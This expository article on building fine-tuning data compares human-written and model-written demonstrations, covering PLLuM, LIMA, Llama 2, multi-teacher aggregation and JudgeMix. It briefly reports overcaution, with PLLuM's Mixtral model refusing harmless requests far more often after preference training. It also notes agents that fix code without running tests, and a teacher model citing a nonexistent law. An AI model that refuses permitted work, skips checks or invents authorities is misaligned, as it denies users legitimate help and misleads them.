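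The resulting training set has about 77,600 examples. The team calls 49% of them organic, meaning people wrote them. Another 44% came from existing language datasets, which the team converted into prompts and answers using templates. Models generated the remaining 7%. By default, the team took at most 1,000 converted examples from any one resource, because these examples were repetitive and could make the model less fluent in conversation.

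Even the organic examples have some model influence. Some are corrected versions of examples from open datasets. For some dialogues, early PLLuM models produced the answers, and annotators checked and refined them. Annotators writing about programming could consult answers from Mixtral, an open model, if they verified them thoroughly.

Such help can influence people more than they realize. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 annotators who labelled texts on subjective questions. Seeing a model's suggestions didn't make them faster, but it made them more confident and significantly changed which labels they chose. Choosing a label is a much smaller task than writing an answer, so the effect on demonstrations could differ.

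### What the Polish examples taught

The clearest evidence in PLLuM that local knowledge matters concerns e-mail. In formal Polish e-mails, the line after a greeting and comma begins with a lowercase letter, and no comma separates the closing phrase from the signature. English does the opposite in both cases. Many Poles ignore these rules, so the pretraining data contained both versions, and early PLLuM models alternated between them. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 well-written e-mail examples were enough to make the model follow the Polish rules.

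Model-written Polish had the opposite problem. An e-mail in the style of GPT-4 successfully asked a professor for an appointment, but it opened with a word-for-word translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health," which sounds unnatural in Polish. It also used English punctuation. A model trained on thousands of such e-mails would presumably learn to write this way.

The models lost some of this improvement when Pęzik and colleagues next trained them on people's preferences between answers, many of which came from models trained mainly on English. Some of the English habits returned, including the e-mail punctuation that SFT had corrected. Careful demonstrations can therefore lose part of their effect if the answers that people later compare don't meet the same standard.

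The examples were much less effective at teaching facts about Poland. The table shows scores on a test of 600 questions about Polish history, culture, grammar and vocabulary. The last column is for models that were first pretrained further on about 150 billion tokens of mostly Polish text.

| Base model | Original developer's instruction-tuned version | Base model with PLLuM examples | Polish pretraining, then PLLuM examples |
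|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 23.0 | 22.3 | 56.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.3 | 32.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7 | 24.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.8 | 38.7 | 65.2 |

Without the Polish pretraining, three of the four models did worse than the versions their original developers had fine-tuned. This weakens the argument that annotators should supply missing facts, at least when a model lacks knowledge of a whole culture. A few dozen examples can teach a model how to punctuate an e-mail, but a country's history is too large to cover even with tens of thousands.

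Pęzik and colleagues conclude from what they observed during development that language-specific human examples are necessary. They didn't train otherwise identical models on human-written and model-written answers to the same prompts. Their synthetic examples also made up a small part of the data and mostly covered different tasks, so the project can't show how much better the human answers were overall.

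### Early successes with small datasets

Several results from 2022 and 2023 suggested that a small, carefully made dataset could beat a much larger one. Ouyang and colleagues compared their SFT model, trained on about 13,000 prompts, with two versions of GPT-3, each trained on about a million examples from FLAN or T0, which are collections of public language datasets rewritten as instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 models as slightly worse than the SFT model on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The difference looks larger in direct comparisons, where annotators preferred the FLAN model's answer to the SFT model's only about 30% of the time, and the T0 model's about 27%.

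The main reason was probably the choice of tasks. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming accounted for about 57%. The result supports collecting examples that resemble real use. It is weak evidence about whether people or models should write the answers, because FLAN and T0 were not collections of chatbot answers.

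In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach this.

LIMA's researchers wrote 200 of its training answers themselves, in a consistent tone. Most of the others came from websites, including 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 200 from wikiHow. From Stack Exchange, they took highly rated answers and removed those that were very short, very long, in the first person or dependent on other answers. LIMA is therefore evidence for careful selection as much as for hiring writers.

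Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-generated examples. This early result favors human-written answers over synthetic ones, but Alpaca's answers came from a GPT-3.5 model that is far weaker than current teacher models.

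In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested the quality of the answers more directly. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples each, one set filtered for quality and style and the other unfiltered. ChatGPT rated the answers of the model trained on filtered data half a point higher on a six-point scale. People had written both sets, so human authorship alone didn't guarantee good training data.

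LIMA's success doesn't show that 1,000 examples are enough preparation for RLHF, because its training stopped at supervised fine-tuning and a strong SFT model can still be a poor starting point for RLHF. The dataset also had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and the model responded unsafely to 6 of 30 sensitive test prompts.

### Why Meta shifted its annotators to comparisons

Meta's 2023 work on Llama 2 also supported the use of human demonstrations at first. The team started with public instruction data but found much of the third-party data too narrow and low-quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand better ones from annotators hired through vendors. Results improved notably, and the team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

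The Llama 2 team also found that the choice of annotation vendor could markedly affect the trained model's performance. To check quality, they manually compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the SFT model. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good as the human ones. The team then put more of its annotation effort into comparisons for RLHF and eventually collected more than 1.4 million, or about 50 for every demonstration.

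Many of the researchers had initially preferred demonstrations because demonstrations give a model more information per example and reinforcement learning was known to be unstable. They later raised two objections to relying on demonstrations.

Even competent annotators vary widely in how they write, and SFT trains the model to reproduce the whole range, including careless answers. Meta's team argued that people are more consistent at comparing two answers than at writing one, so RLHF can make the careless answers rare.

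A model that learns only by imitation can't be expected to write better than its most skilled annotators. But people can judge answers they couldn't have written, as Sharma and colleagues also pointed out, so RLHF can reward an answer that no annotator would have thought of.

Better quality control would partly answer the objection about bad annotations. PLLuM's senior reviewers could correct a careless answer before any model trained on it, and the differences between Meta's vendors suggest that selecting better annotators would also have helped. A harder problem is that a model that only imitates demonstrations has no obvious way to surpass the person or model that wrote them. Because this limit applies to teacher models as well as human annotators, it is a reason to add RLHF whichever source is used.

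The check was also small, at 180 examples, and it compared the model only with the annotators Meta had hired. A specialist writing about their own field might have done much better. Still, the finding led Meta to have models write more of the answers, while people continued to judge them. In later rounds, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt from its largest model and used the one that the reward model scored highest as a new demonstration.

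PLLuM's safety results also show how much comparisons can add. After SFT, its four main models gave unsafe responses to between 71% and 79% of harmful test prompts. After training on more than 40,000 annotated preference examples, they did so for about 1%. This wasn't an equal test of the two methods, because only the preference data concentrated on safety. The models also refused more harmless requests after preference training, and the Mixtral version's rate rose from 0.6% to 8.7%.

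### Annotators who secretly use chatbots

A developer who pays for human writing may unknowingly receive a chatbot's answer instead. The data then comes from an unidentified model and loses any advantage of human authorship.

Soon after ChatGPT became popular, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. Using a classifier trained on older human summaries and new ones from ChatGPT, they estimated that workers had used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. Keystroke records supported the estimate, as the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

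Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of workers on Prolific, a platform designed for research, used chatbots for their task. In a test with 720 other workers, asking them directly not to use chatbots and showing the text as an image they couldn't copy reduced the estimated rate from 28% to 16%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of use admitted it.

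The chatbot summaries kept 40% of the important keywords from the original abstracts, compared with 31% for human summaries, but they were much more similar to one another. Among summaries that appeared to be human, those from workers directly asked not to use a chatbot kept fewer keywords. Banning chatbots can therefore protect variety and human authorship but lower the average quality of answers.

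More recent evidence suggests that annotators' use of chatbots depends heavily on the platform they are recruited from. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a short survey in mid-2025. They estimated that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific used a chatbot, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used one, and they studied survey answers, which are usually much shorter than demonstrations.

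Each check has weaknesses. Xu and Malkin found records of copying and pasting fairly reliable, but a worker can retype a chatbot's answer. Disabling paste makes cheating harder, but it also removes this evidence, and on Mechanical Turk it lowered data quality. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed chatbot use, most often from the writing style or answers that arrived too quickly. Only five of the 44 had used automatic detectors, which are often unreliable.

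These studies involved anonymous workers doing brief tasks, so their percentages may not apply to trained annotators with contracts and regular reviews. But annotators in better-paid work use AI too. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for it. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), the agencies that manage the more than 10,000 contractors doing this work audit it for AI use.

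### What experts write in 2026

Much of the expert work that journalists describe in 2026 goes beyond writing demonstrations. Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them," 凤凰网, 2026) includes an account from a former journalist who had moved into marketing and lost work to AI.

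An AI system interviewed her about her CV. She then signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

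With the criteria, a person or a model can score work that no simple program can check, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write standards for such work. The same criteria can be used to score many answers, while a demonstration shows only one. Experts now spend more of their time defining what a good answer is, which continues the shift that Meta made with Llama 2.

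The ideal answers could still serve as demonstrations, but the workers had no way of knowing this. Managers referred only to "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for. This secrecy makes it harder for annotators to judge what users need, and that ability is supposed to be one of their advantages. The project also ended within days, without warning, which left little time for the kind of training PLLuM gave its annotators. The worker's next job was to rate chatbot conversations on tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

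Some annotators do see what real users ask. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Real prompts are better evidence of what users want than invented ones, but some of the prompts these people read contained sensitive personal information.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists several groups who do higher-paid training work: professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

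## The case for answers generated by several models

In 2023, Meta's researchers were surprised to find that their SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online RLHF textbook, Lambert writes that strong models now write better SFT answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Lambert places the turning point at GPT-4, because earlier models such as GPT-3.5 weren't reliable enough to write or check training data.

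Models can also write more consistently than annotators, whose styles vary. A developer can give a teacher model the same instructions for every prompt. If the answers are too long or too formal, the developer can change the instructions and regenerate the whole set, whereas a team of annotators would need new training and a lot of time to rewrite their answers.

Model-generated datasets can be much larger than human-written ones. PLLuM's annotators wrote about 38,000 examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model trained on 4.2 million solutions to competitive programming problems, all generated by one teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

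One teacher can supply quality, consistency and scale, so using several needs other reasons. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) give two in *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS*: different models are good at different things, and a student that learns from only one teacher may pick up that teacher's biases.

Using several models as teachers can make a fault easier for RLHF to remove, but only if the teachers don't all share it. Suppose one of five teachers opens every answer by praising the question, and the other four never do. A student trained only on that teacher would praise nearly every question, so RLHF would have few praise-free answers to reinforce. A student trained equally on all five would praise about a fifth of the questions, and RLHF could easily make the habit rare.

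### Larger datasets and stronger teachers

Self-Instruct (2022) was one of the first methods for generating SFT data with a model. The developer writes a few example tasks, and the model uses them as a pattern for new tasks and answers. Alpaca (2023) used the same approach. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) note that methods of this kind often lacked variety in their starting examples.

By 2024, large companies were using models for much of this work. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, described a new standard recipe based on reports about Meta's Llama 3.1, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and Apple's models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on preferences in six rounds. In each round, it sampled answers from its models, kept the best for SFT, and then ran DPO. People still supplied preferences, but models wrote most of the answers. NVIDIA replaced much of the human preference data too. Apple used many models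 to generate candidate answers and kept the best one for each prompt.

Public datasets grew at the same time:

| Dataset | Examples | Approximate tokens | Source of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | GPT-3.5 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 939,000 | 500 million | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, other models and people |
| OpenThoughts3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion | QwQ-32B |

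The average example grew from about 200 tokens to more than 8,000, mainly because OpenThoughts3 includes the teacher's long reasoning as well as its final answers.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open training recipe. Its developers generally kept existing answers written by people or leading models. If a prompt had no answer, or one from a weaker model, they usually generated a new one with GPT-4o. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the solutions to their new Python problems.

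OpenThoughts3 used only one teacher. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found that QwQ-32B was the best of three candidates for mathematics, code and science alike. This is some evidence against the idea that each subject needs its own teacher, although all three candidates were general reasoning models and the tests didn't cover tasks such as creative writing.

### The teachers behind recent models

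*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an NVIDIA technical report, names the teachers for most of its SFT data. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Teachers | How NVIDIA chose the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | GLM-5 | A reward model picked the best of several |
| Competitive programming | GPT-OSS-120B | Rejection sampling, which discards failed attempts |
| Fixing software | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B | Rules removed attempts that showed bad habits |
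| Programs for graphics chips | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | Programs had to compile and give correct results, and the fastest one won |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and a specialized version of it supplied another 3.7 million mathematics answers. The final model therefore learned from many teachers, but most prompts had answers from only one or two of them. NVIDIA mainly used its teachers as specialists and didn't compare this with having every teacher answer every prompt.

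Yang and colleagues also used several teacher models, but very unequally. The datasets they list total roughly 27 million examples, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote a large share of them, including 4.9 million chat answers in one dataset. A long list of teachers can therefore make the data look more varied than it is.

Their model still benefited from reinforcement learning. On a set of creative writing prompts, RLHF with a model as the judge raised one checkpoint's score from 40.6 to 71.2. Even SFT on millions of model-written demonstrations had left plenty of room for improvement in creative writing, which programs can't check.

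Other companies reuse these teachers' answers. *Motif 3* (2026) reports an SFT dataset built mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that its developers often used their own older checkpoints as teachers, particularly when the answers should draw on what the model itself knew. They also added a small set of SFT examples for every principle they planned to teach with reinforcement learning, to start the behaviour off.

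### From prompts to a finished dataset

A typical pipeline starts by collecting prompts. The Tülu 3 team gathered about 23 million and used 4% of them for SFT, including 100,000 from real conversations with GPT-4. To fill gaps, they had GPT-4o write new prompts. A model that receives the same request thousands of times tends to repeat itself, so they drew on about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and had GPT-4o write a problem suited to the person described.

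Both sources helped. Without the real conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, fell from 12.4% to 7.5%. Without the persona-based prompts, its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a required number of paragraphs, fell from 72.8% to 53.6%.

The teachers then answer each prompt, often several times. Guha and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question to get much more data from the same questions. For longer conversations, developers can have one model play the user and another the assistant. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA gave the simulated user strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. In some conversations, NVIDIA deliberately used weaker answers for the assistant's earlier turns but trained the student only on the last answer, so the student could learn to continue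 well after a poor reply without learning to write one.

Developers then check the answers. Programs can check mathematics and code, as in RLVR, but developers have to rely on a judge model for an essay or a piece of advice. Agents need further checks because they can finish a task while behaving badly. NVIDIA removed software repairs in which the agent edited code without running the tests, or kept undoing its own changes.

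Some checks rest on weak assumptions. When a programming problem had no tests, Yang and colleagues generally chose longer reasoning, assuming it was more thorough, but longer reasoning could also be confused or repetitive.

Checking answers may also matter less than it seems. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers for each subject, selected half of them in different ways, and trained a student model on each selection. In mathematics, the student trained on a random half scored 64.8% on average, compared with 61.4% for the one trained on answers that a GPT model had verified. No filter in any subject clearly beat using all the answers. Perhaps the filters removed difficult questions along with the wrong answers, or perhaps reasoning that ends in a mistake still contains useful steps. However, Guha and colleagues didn't follow SFT with reinforcement learning, and their results apply to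 reasoning problems, where a wrong answer might do less harm than an unsafe or rude answer would in chat.

Developers also remove duplicates. Yang and colleagues found that about 24% of their coding prompts repeated others. They compared the wording of the prompts and also the problems' sample inputs and outputs, which can match even when two prompts describe the same problem differently.

Training prompts that overlap with test questions are a separate problem, because they make the finished model look better than it is. The Tülu 3 team searched for shared runs of eight tokens and counted a test question as a match if such runs covered more than half of it. They removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset as a result.

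Finally, the developer balances the topics. The Tülu 3 team found a good mixture for each skill, combined the mixtures, and then added or removed datasets where the combined model was weak. Apple changed the share of each component a little at a time, trained a model and measured the effect. Its researchers noticed that the best SFT model didn't always become the best model after RLHF. They therefore also had a reward model pick the best of several sampled answers to see how much each checkpoint could improve, which is much the same purpose pass@k serves.

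More variety isn't always better. When Guha and colleagues kept the number of examples the same, the two best sources of coding questions gave an average score of 41.3%, and the best 16 gave 36.4%. The additional sources brought more variety but worse questions. Adding weak teacher models for variety could also lower scores.

Agents can now run much of this pipeline. Zhao and colleagues built a tool, ANDES, that starts with more than 1,000 scenarios sorted by topic and writes new ones when it has used a topic heavily. One model criticizes each answer and estimates how hard it would be to fix. The tool discards the worst answers and rewrites the rest. It also looks for questions that have different settings but need the same reasoning, such as ten word problems that all require the same calculation.

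Zhao and colleagues tested the tool on PostTrainBench, where an AI agent has to turn small base models into useful assistants. The models trained by an agent using GLM-4.7 averaged 33.4% with the tool and 7.5% without it. The stronger Opus 4.7 reached 28.6% without the tool. The automated pipeline was still well behind the base models' own developers, whose trained versions averaged 51.1%.

### Four ways to combine teachers

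When several teachers answer the same prompt, the developer has to decide what the student will see. Suppose a user writes: "My landlord wants to raise my rent by 15%. Can you help me write a reply?" Four teachers respond:

- Teacher A writes a polite letter asking for a discussion.
- Teacher B lists things to check in the lease but doesn't write a letter.
- Teacher C writes the most persuasive letter, but it cites a law that doesn't exist.
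- Teacher D writes a short letter offering to sign a longer lease in return for a smaller increase.

The developer can pool the answers. The dataset then contains the prompt four times, once with each answer, and the student learns that all four are reasonable responses.

If the developer picks a teacher at random, the prompt appears only once. It might come with B's list, while the next prompt gets an answer from D. Across the whole dataset, each teacher writes about a quarter of the answers.

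To keep the **best-scored** answer, the developer has a judge model rate all four. If the judge doesn't detect the invented law, C's letter might score highest because it is the most persuasive, and the developer would then train the student on it.

An **aggregator** is a model that reads the prompt and all four answers, then writes a new answer. It might start with A's polite letter, add D's offer and mention B's checks in a note at the end. It might also drop the law because it appears only in C, although a poor aggregator could copy it.

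Pooling and random choice have more in common than they appear to. If π₁ to π_n are the teachers' distributions over answers, both methods draw their examples from the average:

$$\bar{\pi}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

With unlimited data, the SFT loss under either method would be lowest when the student matched this average. Pooling gives the student more examples of that average but doesn't make the average answer better.

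Having a judge select the best of several models' answers to each prompt can raise the share of good examples. Suppose each of five teacher models has a 40% chance of writing a good answer to a prompt. If all the answers are pooled, or one is chosen at random, about 40% of the examples are good. If the teachers succeed independently and the judge always picks a good answer when there is one, the share rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. In practice the gain is smaller, because teachers tend to struggle with the same prompts and judges make mistakes.

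An aggregator can produce an answer better than any of the candidates, whereas selection can only return one of them. But because the aggregator writes every answer in the dataset, its own style and habits may appear throughout. That would partly defeat the purpose of using several teachers, which is to dilute each one's faults.

The developer can also save work by choosing a teacher for each prompt in advance, so that only that teacher has to generate an answer. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) describes a router, a model that assigns each prompt to the teacher whose answer it predicts will be best for the student. The best answer for the student may not be the highest-quality one, and identifying it is difficult. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) reports that choosing the answer to which the student assigns the highest average probability can fail when several teachers write long reasoning.

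### Mixture of Agents Alignment

Wang and colleagues tested all four methods with the same student and the same prompts. In their own method, Mixture of Agents Alignment, candidate answers come from four open models, called proposers: WizardLM-8x22B, Qwen2-72B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. A fifth model, the aggregator Qwen1.5-110B, combines these answers into one.

Wang and colleagues used about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, both public collections. In multi-turn conversations, the models answered one turn at a time, with their earlier combined answers as context. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the results for six epochs.

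After SFT, the student went through a round of preference training. It wrote five answers to each of 6,000 prompts. Three models compared every pair of answers in both orders, since models can favour whichever answer comes first. One of the three also combined the assessments into a verdict. The student then trained with DPO on its best and worst answer to each prompt.

The table shows this student's results. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a GPT-4 model compares the student's answers with those of an older GPT-4 version, and the score is a win rate in percent. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers out of 10.

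| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Llama model | 22.3 | 19.5 | 8.01 |
| SFT, random teacher | 25.3 | 26.4 | 8.19 |
| SFT, all five teachers pooled | 27.2 | 26.7 | 8.17 |
| SFT, best-scored answer | 35.6 | 38.6 | 8.36 |
| SFT, aggregated answer | 43.8 | 40.8 | 8.33 |
| Aggregated SFT, then DPO | 57.2 | 48.3 | 8.58 |

Pooling produced five times as much data as random choice, but the scores were almost the same, as would be expected if both methods teach the average of the teachers. Both did worse than training on the answers of a single stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so having several teachers was not enough to make up for lower quality.

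Selection accounts for much of the improvement. On Arena-Hard, keeping the best answer added about 12 points over a random teacher, and aggregation added another 2. Aggregation added more on AlpacaEval 2, about 8 points, but selection was slightly ahead on MT-Bench. The student trained on aggregated answers also beat the one trained on GPT-4o's answers, except on MT-Bench.

In another comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the prompts almost the same but trained the student on the answers that UltraFeedback and UltraChat already contained. The student's Arena-Hard score was 11.7, lower than before any of this training. A model that has already learned to follow instructions can get worse if it is then trained on poor answers.

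By combining several models' answers, the method can also produce a student that is better than any single teacher. In a smaller test, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B proposed answers, and Gemma combined them. Gemma, already the strongest of the three, then trained on the combined answers and improved from 40.6 to 44.0 on Arena-Hard. The three-model system still scored higher, at 48.1.

These results have several limitations. The students were already instruction-tuned, so the experiments don't show how well aggregated answers would prepare a base model for RLHF. Only models scored the answers, and they may rate thorough, well-organized answers higher than users would. Wang and colleagues also chose their combination of models by comparing scores on the same three benchmarks.

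The size of the gain is uncertain too. The main results list the original Llama model's Arena-Hard score as 19.5, but two other comparisons in the same paper list it as 28.0. If the higher figure is correct, aggregation added about 13 points instead of 21, and the students with pooled or random teachers did slightly worse than the original model.

The Llama student got worse at some skills. Its score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 66.7% to 57.9% after SFT and to 53.5% after DPO. Wang and colleagues describe a recovery during DPO. The average over four knowledge and reasoning tests did recover, but a large gain on science questions hides the further loss in coding. More coding prompts in the SFT data might have prevented the decline in coding.

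Using several judges in the preference stage seems to have helped less than using several teachers. With Gemma-2-27B as the only judge, the student scored 48.8 on Arena-Hard, slightly higher than with the combined judges, and 56.8 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly lower.

Aggregated answers may give a student a wider range of responses to sample from, which could make it a better starting point for reinforcement learning than its SFT score suggests. Wang and colleagues ran preference training only on students that had learned from aggregated answers, so their experiments neither confirm this nor rule it out.

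### Mixing models within one task

Agents carry out tasks in many steps, so a developer can also switch between models partway through a demonstration. This addresses a weakness of demonstrations written entirely by a strong model. The strong model rarely makes the mistakes that the weaker model being trained will make, so its demonstrations don't show how to recover from them. When the weaker model later opens the wrong file or calls the wrong tool, it is in a situation that its training didn't cover.

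Some developers already correct particular steps. For Motif 3, a preliminary model identified the decisions that had caused attempts to fail. The developers then generated similar situations and added better actions to the training data.

*JudgeMix* (Hsieh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic method, developed at Apple. The student starts the task and proposes an action. A judge, usually the same model as the expert, decides whether the action is a correct and useful step. If so, the student's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the expert chooses a different action, and then the student tries the next step.

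Suppose the task is to find last month's electricity bill and send it to a flatmate. The student searches the inbox correctly but tries to send the wrong attachment. The judge rejects this step, the expert selects the right file, and the student continues. The method also lets the mistake happen in a separate copy of the task and records what the expert would do next, so the student can learn both to avoid the mistake and to fix it.

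At every recorded step, the expert's action is the answer the student trains on. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\omega_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^*\mid h_t)\big]$$

where *h_t* is everything that has happened in the task so far, *a_t*\* is the expert's action, and ω_t is a weight. The weight is 1 where the judge rejected the student's own action and a smaller number, *w*, where the judge accepted it. The student therefore learns most from the steps it got wrong, and there is less pressure to replace its own way of doing things when that already works.

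Hsieh and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models as students, with GLM-5.1 or GLM-5.2 as the expert. AppWorld tests models on everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, and AutomationBench tests them on office work in business software. The table shows the share of tasks the students completed. "Random switching" is their version of DAgger, an older method that randomly picks the student or the expert to take each step.

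| Student and test | Before training | Expert alone | Random switching | JudgeMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, AppWorld, familiar tools | 0.1% | 32.1% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| 2B, AppWorld, new tools | 0.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 23.3% |
| 9B, AppWorld, familiar tools | 25.2% | 77.4% | 77.0% | 78.7% |
| 9B, AppWorld, new tools | 15.4% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.8% |
| 9B, AutomationBench, familiar tasks | 4.0% | 17.8% | 21.0% | 28.5% |
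| 9B, AutomationBench, unfamiliar tasks | 1.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 15.1% |

JudgeMix gave the best result in every row, but its advantage varied widely. The advantage was large for the weak student and on familiar office tasks. On unfamiliar office tasks, JudgeMix performed practically the same as random switching. For the larger student on AppWorld, other ways of mixing the two models, including a form of on-policy distillation, came within about 3 points of JudgeMix.

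Much of the benefit for the smaller student came from examples of recovering from mistakes. Without them, its score on AppWorld's familiar tools fell from 40.9% to 33.4%, barely above the result with expert demonstrations alone. The larger student lost only about 1 point, probably because it made fewer mistakes. The larger student did best with *w* at 0, training only on steps where its own action had been wrong, while the smaller one did best at 0.5. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that a weak student may choose the right action for poor reasons, in which case the expert's version is still worth learning.

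The comparison wasn't entirely equal. Every method could generate eight attempts per task, but JudgeMix also needed a judgement at every step and extra expert actions after mistakes. JudgeMix depends on a judge that can recognize progress, which is harder in open-ended work than in an app with a clear goal. Hsieh and colleagues stopped after SFT, so they didn't test whether the advantage would last through reinforcement learning. Because the examples depend on one student's mistakes, a developer has to generate a new dataset for each student, whereas ordinary expert demonstrations can train any number of models.

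## The case for combining human and model work

People and models can split the work of making a demonstration, which consists of supplying the prompt, writing the answer, setting the standard for a good answer and checking the result. For the rent letter, a tenant could supply the prompt, four models could draft replies, a housing lawyer could list what a good reply must contain, and a fifth model could check the drafts against that list.

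Supporters of combining human and model work decide separately whether people or models should do each part. They argue that people should do the work that models do badly, or the work where one human decision can improve many answers.

### Real prompts with a model's answers

Ma and colleagues tested whether SFT still benefits from human prompts now that models can write both prompts and answers. They took the opening message of each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed toxic conversations and duplicates, and kept about 454,000 prompts. They replaced the logged answers with two new sets, one from Llama 3.1 405B and one from the much smaller Gemma 2 27B.

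They compared these datasets with Magpie, which used no human prompts. Magpie gave an instruction-tuned model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continued with a plausible user message, which a model then answered.

The table shows how four base models scored on MT-Bench after training on each dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Student | Model-written prompts, Llama 70B answers | Real prompts, Llama 405B answers | Real prompts, Gemma 27B answers |
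|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.40 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.47 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.61 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.85 | 6.49 | 5.44 |

Real prompts gave the best result for three of the four student models. OLMo 2 did better with Magpie, but only on follow-up questions. On the first question of each conversation, it scored 7.50 with real prompts and Llama 405B's answers, against 7.16 with Magpie. The Magpie dataset contained multi-turn conversations, while the new datasets were single-turn.

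The table doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because a smaller Llama model wrote the Magpie answers. In two further tests with Llama 3.1 8B, Ma and colleagues used the same teacher and number of examples for real and model-written prompts. With 49,052 examples answered by Llama 405B, the student scored 6.20 with real prompts and 5.61 with model-written ones. With 200,000 examples answered by Gemma, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

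To match the sizes, they kept the examples from their own datasets that a model scored highest. They borrowed this filter from Magpie, but in the smaller test it kept only about the top ninth of their data, so some of the advantage may come from having more examples to choose from.

The answers made an even larger difference than the prompts. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which 25 models had written by 2023, it scored 4.10. Having Gemma pick the best answer for prompts with more than one raised the score only to 4.15, compared with 6.82 for new answers from Llama 405B. This is a weak test of selection because the dataset had only about 1.6 conversations per distinct prompt, so Gemma often had nothing to choose between. Still, the results suggest that developers can keep a good collection of real prompts and replace the answers when a better teacher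 appears.

These experiments support collecting prompts from real users. They can't show whether people or models write better answers, because models wrote the answers in every dataset. A model also did all the judging, and training stopped after SFT.

Ma and colleagues then machine-translated the prompts into Japanese and had the same two teachers answer them in Japanese. Four of the five student models trained on Gemma's answers scored higher on Japanese MT-Bench than the versions released by their developers. Students trained on Gemma's answers also scored about 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than those trained on Llama 405B's, although the teachers' own scores differed by only about 0.3.

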